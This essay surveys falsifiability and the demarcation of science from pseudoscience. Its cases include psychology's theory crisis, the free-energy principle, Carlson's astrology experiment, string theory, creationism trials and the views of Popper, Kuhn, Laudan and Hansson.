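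In 2019 the psychologists Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that psychology had a "theory crisis" as well as a problem with unreliable findings. They thought many psychological theories suggest hypotheses without implying them. If a prediction does not follow from a theory, its failure is no reason to reject the theory, and preregistering the prediction does not change this. They recommended stating theories as mathematical or computer models, so that others can work out what follows from them.

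Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann argued in 2021 that the problem has other causes as well. Psychologists have too few well-established phenomena for a theory to explain, and they are often unsure what their questionnaires measure. It is also hard to find out whether one mental state causes another, because almost anything that changes one will change others too.

Even a theory with precise equations is hard to test if its supporters can choose whichever measure agrees with it. The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* gives the example "coffee makes you alert". Researchers could measure alertness in several ways and get different answers.

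### Hard to vary

The British physicist David Deutsch thinks that good explanations must be hard to vary as well as falsifiable. He contrasts two explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. Astronomers explain it by the tilt of the earth's axis. The myth is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it is false because Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But a believer could easily change the story so that Demeter keeps the warmth for whichever place she is visiting. It would be harder for an astronomer to change the tilt, because it also determines the length of the days and the height of the sun.

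Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to make this exact, as part of a study of how to explain the workings of neural networks. They give an explanation *E* the score:

*hv*(*E*) = log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

Here *k* measures how complicated the explanation is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. If both terms are in bits, an extra assumption that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 2<sup>10</sup> (1,024) times more probable.

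This test detects unnecessary additions well, but it does not quite capture Deutsch's idea. Replacing Demeter with another god might leave the myth's score the same. The myth would then pass, because no small change improves it, even though it is very easy to vary. The definition would need to require that small changes make an explanation worse.

### The free-energy principle

Supporters of the free-energy principle, a framework developed by the British neuroscientist Karl Friston, accept that it is not falsifiable. In its best-known form, it holds that the brain acts to minimise surprise, meaning how improbable its sensations are according to its own model of the world. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes it as arguably the most ambitious theory of the brain available.

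Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, begin by asking what a thing must do if it exists. They define a thing by a boundary between its internal states and its surroundings, and assume that it keeps returning to certain characteristic states. They then derive that its internal states will behave as if they were inferring what is outside. Because this result follows from the definitions, no observation of a brain could refute it.

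Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action, which physicists use to calculate how objects move. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) disputes the comparison, because objects might have turned out not to move as the principle of least action describes. It suggests a comparison with Noether's theorem instead, which links symmetries in a system's equations to quantities that stay constant and is mathematically true whatever the world is like. Friston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may be a better analogy. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) also describes the free energy principle as a formal structure with no specific empirical content.

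Scientists can still use a theorem to build falsifiable theories. To apply the free-energy principle to an animal, a researcher must specify what the animal expects and how its sensations arise. Friston and colleagues say that in doing so she commits to a falsifiable theory. Active inference is the account of behaviour based on the principle. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) likewise describes it as falsifiable and mentions recent attempts to distinguish it from its rivals.

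It is hard to decide what a successful prediction supports. Critics have asked why animals, if they act to minimise surprise, do not sit in dark rooms, where nothing surprising happens. Friston answers that an animal's model includes the expectation that it will eat and explore, so staying in the dark would surprise it. This answer is reasonable if the researcher has independent evidence of what the animal expects. If she infers its expectations from its behaviour, any behaviour will fit the theory.

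If one model fails, supporters can also replace it and keep the principle, as Newton's followers kept his laws. If they do this, they should not count every successful model as evidence for the principle. The 2019 discussion of the principle and the brain argues that the central issue is how to assign credit and blame to the assumptions. One way is to remove or replace an assumption and see whether the predictions get worse.

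### Turning a slogan into a test

A researcher could use this advice to turn "coffee makes you alert" into a theory that might fail. The numbers here are invented.

1. **Choose a measure and predict an amount.** She predicts that 200 milligrams of caffeine will shorten people's reaction times by 10 to 30 milliseconds an hour later. She takes the range from earlier studies, not from the data she is about to collect.
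2. **Work out the chance of succeeding by luck.** If a drink could plausibly change reaction times by anything from −50 to +50 milliseconds, a worthless theory has a 20 per cent chance of being right. A prediction that coffee merely helps would have a 50 per cent chance.
3. **Find a prediction that a rival theory would not make.** People might react faster only because they expect coffee to help. She therefore gives some people decaffeinated coffee without telling them, and predicts that the others will still be faster.
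4. **Collect enough data to detect a failure.** If reaction times have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, she needs about 770 people in each group to measure the difference to within 5 milliseconds.
5. **Check the auxiliary hypotheses separately.** She tests people's saliva for caffeine, so that she cannot explain a failure afterwards by supposing that they did not absorb it.
6. **Register the plan.** She records the measure, the analysis and the results that would count against the theory.
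7. **Test any new explanation on new people.** If the prediction fails, she may notice that coffee helped only those who rarely drink it. This could be a real discovery, but she needs a new group of volunteers to find out.

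## Does falsifiability separate science from non-science?

Falsifiability separates science from non-science only if it is both sufficient, meaning that every falsifiable theory belongs to empirical science, and necessary, meaning that no unfalsifiable theory does. A psychologist who predicts how many milliseconds coffee will take off people's reaction times is making a falsifiable claim. So is an astrologer who predicts that people's birth charts will match their scores on a personality test, but few people would call astrology a science. Critics have offered counterexamples to both sufficiency and necessity.

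### Testing the astrologers

Popper complained that astrologers make their predictions too vague to fail. But some astrologers have agreed to predictions that could fail, most famously in an experiment by the physicist Shawn Carlson. Carlson (1983) explained in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* that astrologers usually dismissed unfavourable tests for testing claims that no serious astrologer believed, so he asked respected astrologers to help design his experiment. *Nature* published the results in 1985.

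Volunteers gave the time and place of their birth, from which a computer worked out a natal chart, a map of the positions of the sun, moon and planets at that moment. They also took the California Personality Inventory, a test with 480 true-or-false questions that scores people on 18 scales, such as dominance. An astrologer then received one volunteer's chart and three personality profiles, the volunteer's own and two chosen at random, and had to pick the one that matched the chart. Neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew whose profile was whose. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the astrologers who advised Carlson predicted a success rate of at least half.

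The astrologers matched 40 of 116 charts correctly. Guessing would have given about 39 correct matches, and the advisers' prediction implied at least 58. Carlson had decided beforehand to reject a hypothesis if the result was at least 2.5 standard deviations from its prediction. The result was 3.3 standard deviations below 58.

In another part of the experiment, 83 volunteers tried to pick out the astrologer's description of them from a set of three, and 28 succeeded. Carlson drew no conclusion from this, because volunteers had also failed to recognise their own scores on the personality test. That failure also raises a doubt about the main result, since the astrologers may have failed because the profiles were hard to interpret. Teresa Hamilton, an astrologer Carlson had consulted, complained that the three profiles were often very similar and that he had followed none of her suggestions.

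Other researchers have dealt with both problems. *The Astrotest* describes an experiment by Geoffrey Dean, who gave 45 astrologers the charts of 60 very introverted and 60 very extraverted people. The astrologers could tell the two groups apart no better than by guessing. Discover's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?* reports an experiment in which 52 volunteers each tried to tell their own results from someone else's. About 80 per cent recognised their own personality scores, but the volunteers did no better than chance with their astrological readings.

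In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009), Ertel argued that Carlson had analysed his data badly. The astrologers had named a second choice as well as a first, and one of the two was right 86 times, compared with about 77 expected by chance. Guessing would do at least this well about 5 per cent of the time. The astrologers had also rated how well each profile fitted, and they tended to rate the right ones slightly higher. Ertel thought these results were not enough to verify astrology but made Carlson's verdict untenable. Defenders of astrology still cite his analysis, for example in *Defense of Emergent Effects in Astrology Research* (2023).

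Ertel called the ratings a replication, but they came from the same astrologers judging the same profiles, so they are not independent evidence. He was right, however, that the experiment could not rule out a slight ability, although Carlson had refuted what the astrologers predicted. Forty correct matches are about 280 times as likely under guessing as under a success rate of 50 per cent, but only about twice as likely under guessing as under a success rate of 40 per cent.

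Young-earth creationists, who believe that God created the world a few thousand years ago, also make testable claims. Pigliucci (2013) points out in *Pseudoscience* that evidence from geology, physics, chemistry and biology refutes their view of the earth's age. Creationists can avoid refutation by changing the claim. In 1857 the English naturalist Philip Gosse suggested that God had created the earth with fossils already in the rocks, so that it looked old from the start. No observation could contradict that, but most creationists have preferred to argue about the evidence.

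The American philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1983 that Popper's criterion counts as scientific "every crank claim that makes ascertainably false assertions". If "scientific" means deserving the trust people give science, his objection is decisive. But Popper's logical definition only identifies claims that observation can contradict, and "the earth is six thousand years old" is such a claim. Popper could consistently call it both empirical and false.

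### Life on Europa and other universes

A different kind of counterexample challenges the claim that a hypothesis must be falsifiable to be scientific. Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, considers the hypothesis that there is life in the ocean beneath the surface of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. A probe that found nothing would not falsify this hypothesis, because life might still exist somewhere deeper or have a chemistry the instruments cannot recognise. Šekrst concludes that falsifiability cannot be the only test of whether a hypothesis is legitimate science.

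This example counts against requiring scientists to be able to refute a hypothesis now. It is a weaker objection to Popper's logical criterion, which allows for observations that nobody can yet make. Europa's ocean is finite, so scientists could in principle finish searching it, if biologists could say what would count as life. "There is life somewhere beyond the earth" is a better counterexample because it is a purely existential statement. However, Popper allowed such statements into science as part of a larger testable theory.

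The best-known dispute about whether a theory must be falsifiable to count as science concerns string theory, which holds that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. Physicists would probably need a collider about a million billion times more powerful than the Large Hadron Collider to detect the strings directly. The theory also seems to permit an enormous number of possible universes, often put at 10<sup>500</sup>, with different particles and forces. Some cosmologists think many universes really exist, in a "multiverse" that we mostly cannot observe.

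In 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk wrote in *Nature* that some physicists were trying to exempt theories from testing because the theories were elegant or explained a lot. They proposed asking a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to give it up. If no evidence would, they argued, the theory was not scientific.

The physicist Sean Carroll replied in a 2018 paper that the multiverse is a consequence of other theories, and that physicists can judge those theories by how well they account for what we see. Physicists already accept some unobservable things for this reason. For example, nobody outside a black hole can see inside it, but general relativity describes the inside and has passed many tests elsewhere. If Carroll is right, the multiverse may also differ from an idle addition such as the ceremony that forces the devil to appear, because physicists may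 be unable to remove the other universes without changing the theory that implies them.

A consequence is only as credible as the theory behind it, however, and physicists have not tested string theory as they have tested general relativity. The multiverse's most impressive success is a prediction about the energy of empty space. Steven Weinberg argued in 1987 that if this energy varies between universes, observers should expect to find a small value, because galaxies could not form where it was large. Astronomers found a small positive value in 1998. This gives the multiverse some support, but Weinberg's argument allowed a wide range of values, and nobody knows how to calculate how common each value should be.

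String theorists have continued to look for tests. In *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider* (2025), Matthew Baumgart and colleagues argued that no known version of the theory produces a particular family of five related particles, so finding that family would be strong evidence against it. Supporters could still hope that an unknown version does produce it. Also in 2025, the DESI survey of distant galaxies reported signs that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, is weakening. Some string theorists had conjectured that their theory forbids constant dark energy, while others had built models in which it is constant. Unless they settle this disagreement, a firm measurement would refute either the conjecture or those models, but not string theory itself.

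Šekrst describes the evidence for string theory and the multiverse as mainly mathematical. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that physicists can have other reasons to trust string theory, including their failure to find an equally good alternative. This failure is weak evidence, because physicists also failed for two centuries to find a good alternative to Newton's theory of gravity before general relativity replaced it.

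String theory is probably falsifiable in Popper's logical sense, because results from a powerful enough collider could contradict it. So it is not a clear counterexample to the claim that a theory must be falsifiable to be scientific. But knowing that string theory is falsifiable in this sense is little help to a funding body deciding whether to spend money on it.

### From statements to conduct

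Popper knew that his critics regarded astrology and similar doctrines as falsifiable and false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied in 1974 that a doctrine loses its scientific status if its supporters break "the methodological rule that we must accept falsification". Under this rule, an astrologer who ignores Carlson's results would not be doing science, but the claim Carlson tested could still be scientific.

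The reply shifts the criterion from statements to people's conduct. The sentence "the positions of the planets at birth affect personality" has the same potential falsifiers whoever says it. If its status depends on conduct, it can be scientific when Carlson tests it and unscientific when a believer repeats it after many failed tests. This is a reasonable way to use the word "scientific", but it is not the logical criterion. In 1989 Popper again insisted that falsifiability concerns only the logical structure of statements.

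The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why it matters how people respond to criticism. A palaeontologist mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's, and a creationist believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Both are wrong, but the palaeontologist will probably change her mind when her colleagues explain the mistake, while the creationist will probably avoid the strongest arguments against the belief.

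A rule about conduct needs to specify when people must accept a refutation. This is hard to do, as shown by how long physicists kept Newton's laws after finding the problem with Mercury. It is also unclear whose conduct counts. A stubborn chemist does not make chemistry unscientific, because other chemists can check her work. The philosopher Tom Settle argued in 1971 that science depends more on criticism within institutions than on every scientist being open-minded.

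### Kuhn's astrologers

Kuhn thought that Popper had misunderstood what was wrong with astrology. Astrologers in earlier centuries had made many predictions that definitely failed. They explained these failures by saying that a person's future depended on a huge number of influences and that a small mistake about the time of birth could spoil a forecast. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in these explanations, because doctors and weather forecasters gave similar reasons for their own mistakes.

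Kuhn thought astrology differed from astronomy because astrologers had no puzzles to solve. If an astronomer predicted a planet's position wrongly, he could take new measurements or adjust the orbit, and other astronomers could check whether he had improved the prediction. An astrologer's failed prediction had too many possible causes, most of them beyond his knowledge or control, so he could not use it to improve his methods. Kuhn concluded that astrology had never been a science, even when most educated people believed in it.

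Popper answered that astrologers did solve puzzles, so Kuhn's criterion would make astrology a science. He also complained that Kuhn was replacing a rational criterion with a sociological one, a change he called a "major disaster". The first objection depends on what counts as a puzzle. Casting a horoscope requires difficult calculations, but Kuhn meant problems whose solutions lead to better predictions, and Popper did not show that astrologers had such problems. Kuhn's account also has a practical advantage, because historians can examine what members of a field did after their predictions failed without deciding when they should have given up.

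### Falsifiability in court

In 1981 Arkansas passed a law requiring public schools that taught evolution to give equal treatment to "creation science". Opponents sued in *McLean v. Arkansas*, because the US Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion. According to Bárdos and Tuboly, the philosopher Michael Ruse testified that a claim must be falsifiable to be scientific. Judge William Overton struck down the law in January 1982, ruling that its purpose was to promote religion and that creation science was not science. He listed five features of science, largely taken from Ruse: it is guided by natural law, explains things by natural law, is testable, reaches only tentative conclusions and is falsifiable.

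Laudan agreed that the law was bad but thought the court's argument was worse than useless. Creationists had made claims about the age of the earth and a worldwide flood that scientists had refuted. By calling creationism unfalsifiable, he argued, the court had let creationists avoid hearing that the evidence was against them. Overton had noted that members of one creationist society had to declare their belief in the literal truth of the Bible. Laudan replied that a doctrine should be judged by how well the evidence supports it, not by how stubborn its supporters are.

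Ruse answered that the Constitution does not forbid schools from teaching bad science. To win the case, lawyers had to show that creationism was religion, not that it was false. This is a good defence of the legal strategy but not of falsifiability as a criterion for science. Overton could have reached the same decision from the evidence of religious purpose alone.

The US Supreme Court discussed falsifiability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two children born with malformed limbs blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea during pregnancy. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not shown that the drug caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier studies.

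Until then, many courts had admitted scientific evidence only if experts in the field generally accepted the methods behind it. The Supreme Court told judges to decide whether an expert's reasoning is reliable. It suggested that they consider whether a theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether it is generally accepted. Justice Harry Blackmun quoted Popper to support the question about testing. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the opinion, wrote that he did not know what it meant to say that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability.

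Daubert v. Merrell Dow shows how little falsifiability decides by itself. The claim that Bendectin causes birth defects is falsifiable, and researchers had tested it repeatedly. When the case went back to a lower court, the judges excluded the families' evidence, partly because the experts had done their work for the lawsuit and had not published it. The useful parts of the Supreme Court's list of factors for judging scientific evidence were about whether anyone had tested the claim and how well.

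### Laudan's case for giving up

Laudan set out a general argument against demarcation in his 1983 essay *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, which can be stated in five steps:

1. A criterion must agree with most of our firm judgements about what is science, and it must identify some feature that makes science more worthy of belief.
2. It must give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A necessary condition alone could never show that something is a science, and a sufficient condition alone could never show that something isn't.
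3. Philosophers since Aristotle have failed to find such conditions.
4. The activities we call sciences are so varied that they probably have no such feature in common.
5. We should therefore stop asking what is scientific and ask which claims the evidence supports.

Many philosophers accepted his conclusion. In a survey published in 1997, 89 per cent of 176 members of the American Philosophy of Science Association said that no universal criterion separates science from non-science.

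The standard in the second step is too strict for many purposes. A school board that wants to keep creationism out of science lessons needs only a necessary condition that creationism fails. We also use many words without being able to give necessary and sufficient conditions for them. Pigliucci gives the example of "game", which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made famous. We can tell that chess is a game and war is not, even though competition is neither necessary for a game, since people play solitaire, nor sufficient, since businesses compete.

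The third step is an argument from past failure, and such arguments are weak when people are still making progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, also by Pigliucci, argues that philosophers made progress by learning why simple criteria fail. The fourth step is plausible, but it rules out only a feature that all sciences share, and members of a group can resemble one another without all sharing any single feature.

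Laudan's fifth step is good advice in a courtroom or a laboratory, but people cannot always follow it. Pigliucci compares calling a field pseudoscience to a judge dismissing a frivolous lawsuit. If astrologers have repeatedly failed tests, a funding body can reasonably reject their next proposal without studying it in detail. The label saves time, but only if someone has already examined the evidence. Laudan's argument succeeds against any single, timeless formula, including Popper's, but it does not show that the distinction is useless.

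### Counting criteria

Many philosophers responded to these problems by using several criteria at once. The philosopher Martin Mahner adopted a list of ten conditions from another philosopher, Mario Bunge. They include a community of trained researchers, up-to-date knowledge from neighbouring fields, and a growing body of tested results. One option is to call a field scientific if it meets at least seven of the ten. Bárdos and Tuboly note that 176 different combinations of conditions would meet this threshold.

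Sciences can form a group without a feature common to all of them. If each science meets seven of ten conditions, any two must share at least four, and any three must share at least one. Four may have no condition in common, because each can lack three, so every condition can be missing from at least one of them.

The choice of seven is arbitrary, however, and some conditions surely matter more than others. Philosophers have suggested weighting them, but nobody has found a principled way to choose the weights. The lists also keep growing. In 2017 the philosopher Angelo Fasce collected 70 criteria from 21 published lists.

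Pigliucci prefers to plot fields on a graph, with the amount of empirical knowledge on one axis and the depth of theoretical understanding on the other. Evolutionary biology scores highly on both. Psychology has plenty of data but no theory that covers the whole subject, while string theory has elaborate mathematics and almost no direct evidence. Astrology scores poorly on both. The graph explains why string theory and astrology seem so different even though neither has passed an impressive test. But it has no line between science and non-science, and Fasce objects that officials need one to decide what to fund. Pigliucci replies that most decisions are easy, and that in borderline cases officials must use their judgement and accept that they may be wrong.

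### Hansson and the border metaphor

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defines pseudoscience by its unreliability instead of its logical form. He calls a statement pseudoscientific if it meets three conditions:

- It concerns a subject that science studies, including history and the other humanities.
- It is so unreliable that nobody should trust it.
- It belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge on the subject.

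The last condition in Hansson's definition separates pseudoscience from ordinary bad work. A biochemist who does careless experiments on many topics is a bad scientist, but if those experiments all support the same unorthodox theory about muscle proteins and she keeps promoting it, most people would call her work pseudoscience. The definition also allows a statement's status to change. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but someone who insisted today that it is exactly true would be promoting pseudoscience.

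This definition does not tell us which statements are unreliable, and Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, argues that philosophers should not look for one that does. He thinks the word "demarcation" has misled them. It usually takes specialist knowledge to tell whether a claim about vaccines or the climate is pseudoscientific, whereas anyone can see which side of a marked border a house is on. Hansson therefore wants philosophers to define pseudoscience and scientists in each field to diagnose it.

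This is convincing for most disputed claims, and it explains why no purely logical test could separate science from non-science. But it works only if we already know who the experts are. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates concludes that only someone who knows medicine can tell a real doctor from a fake one. Homeopaths, who treat patients with extremely diluted substances, also claim to be experts and have their own journal.

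A good test can sometimes let outsiders judge a claim without being experts in the field it comes from. In 1784 the king of France appointed a commission that included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier to investigate Mesmer's claim that he could heal people with an invisible force. The commissioners found that blindfolded patients reacted when they wrongly believed someone was directing the force at them, and often did not react when someone was. The commissioners could discover this without expertise in mesmerism because they knew how to design an experiment and Mesmer's followers had made a claim that could fail it.

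### Imitation and attitude

Boudry doubts that anyone can give a general account of what makes a claim reliable, so he also doubts that anyone can define pseudoscience by its lack of reliability. He suggests looking instead at how people make a weak doctrine seem well supported. A theory can be wrong in countless ways, but there are fewer ways to create a false impression of good evidence. People in very different fields use similar ones. They borrow technical vocabulary, claim that the establishment is persecuting them, and protect the doctrine from criticism with the kinds of defences already described.

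These signs are useful warnings, especially for people who cannot judge the evidence themselves. But they can mislead in both directions, so someone still has to check the evidence. Some researchers with good ideas have met unfair resistance, and a tarot reader who never pretends to be a scientist may still give worthless advice.

Bárdos and Tuboly suggest moving the discussion from method to attitude. They draw on the American philosopher Lee McIntyre, who holds that scientists care about empirical evidence and are willing to change their theories in response to it. McIntyre claims only that people without this attitude are not doing science, not that everyone who has it is a scientist. This approach avoids Laudan's demand for necessary and sufficient conditions and resembles Popper's view that a critical attitude matters more than a formal criterion.

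Bárdos and Tuboly also describe the main difficulty, which is that many supporters of pseudoscience collect evidence and revise their views. Samuel Hahnemann, the founder of homeopathy, gathered a lot of data and ran some early medical trials. Scientists, meanwhile, often reject results from rival laboratories. McIntyre answers that we should look at whether a whole community shares the attitude. This helps because outsiders can only guess at a person's motives, but they can observe whether a community publishes failed experiments or drops treatments that do not work. But attitude then means how a community treats evidence, so we still have to decide how long its members may defend a theory after it fails a test.

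### Agreement without a criterion

Hansson has pointed out that philosophers and scientists agree almost completely that astrology, creationism, homeopathy and Holocaust denial are pseudosciences, but disagree about what makes them so. Kuhn noticed that his own criterion and Popper's led to nearly the same list of sciences.

People probably agree on the clear cases of non-science because those cases fail in many ways at once. Astrologers' predictions have failed careful tests, but astrologers have not improved their methods as a result, and many still present astrology as reliable knowledge. Almost any sensible criterion will therefore exclude it. People argue about psychoanalysis and string theory, where the criteria give different answers.

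Another explanation is that philosophers build their criteria to fit the familiar cases. Laudan required this, and one recent proposal sets the pass mark for science at the score of the lowest-scoring field that everyone accepts as science. If so, agreement with those cases is weak evidence for any criterion, just as a good fit is weak evidence for a flexible theory. A better test is to ask what each criterion would have implied about a theory when it was still unclear whether the theory would succeed.

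Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and many geologists ridiculed the idea until the 1960s. The philosopher Gregory Dawes has suggested that exclusion from the scientific community's research gives us some reason to call a theory pseudoscientific. That standard would have counted against Wegener's theory for several decades in many countries. His theory would have been scientific from the start by Popper's criterion, because Wegener said that surveyors should be able to measure Greenland moving away from Europe. He expected it to move by metres a year, but it actually moves about two centimetres a year.
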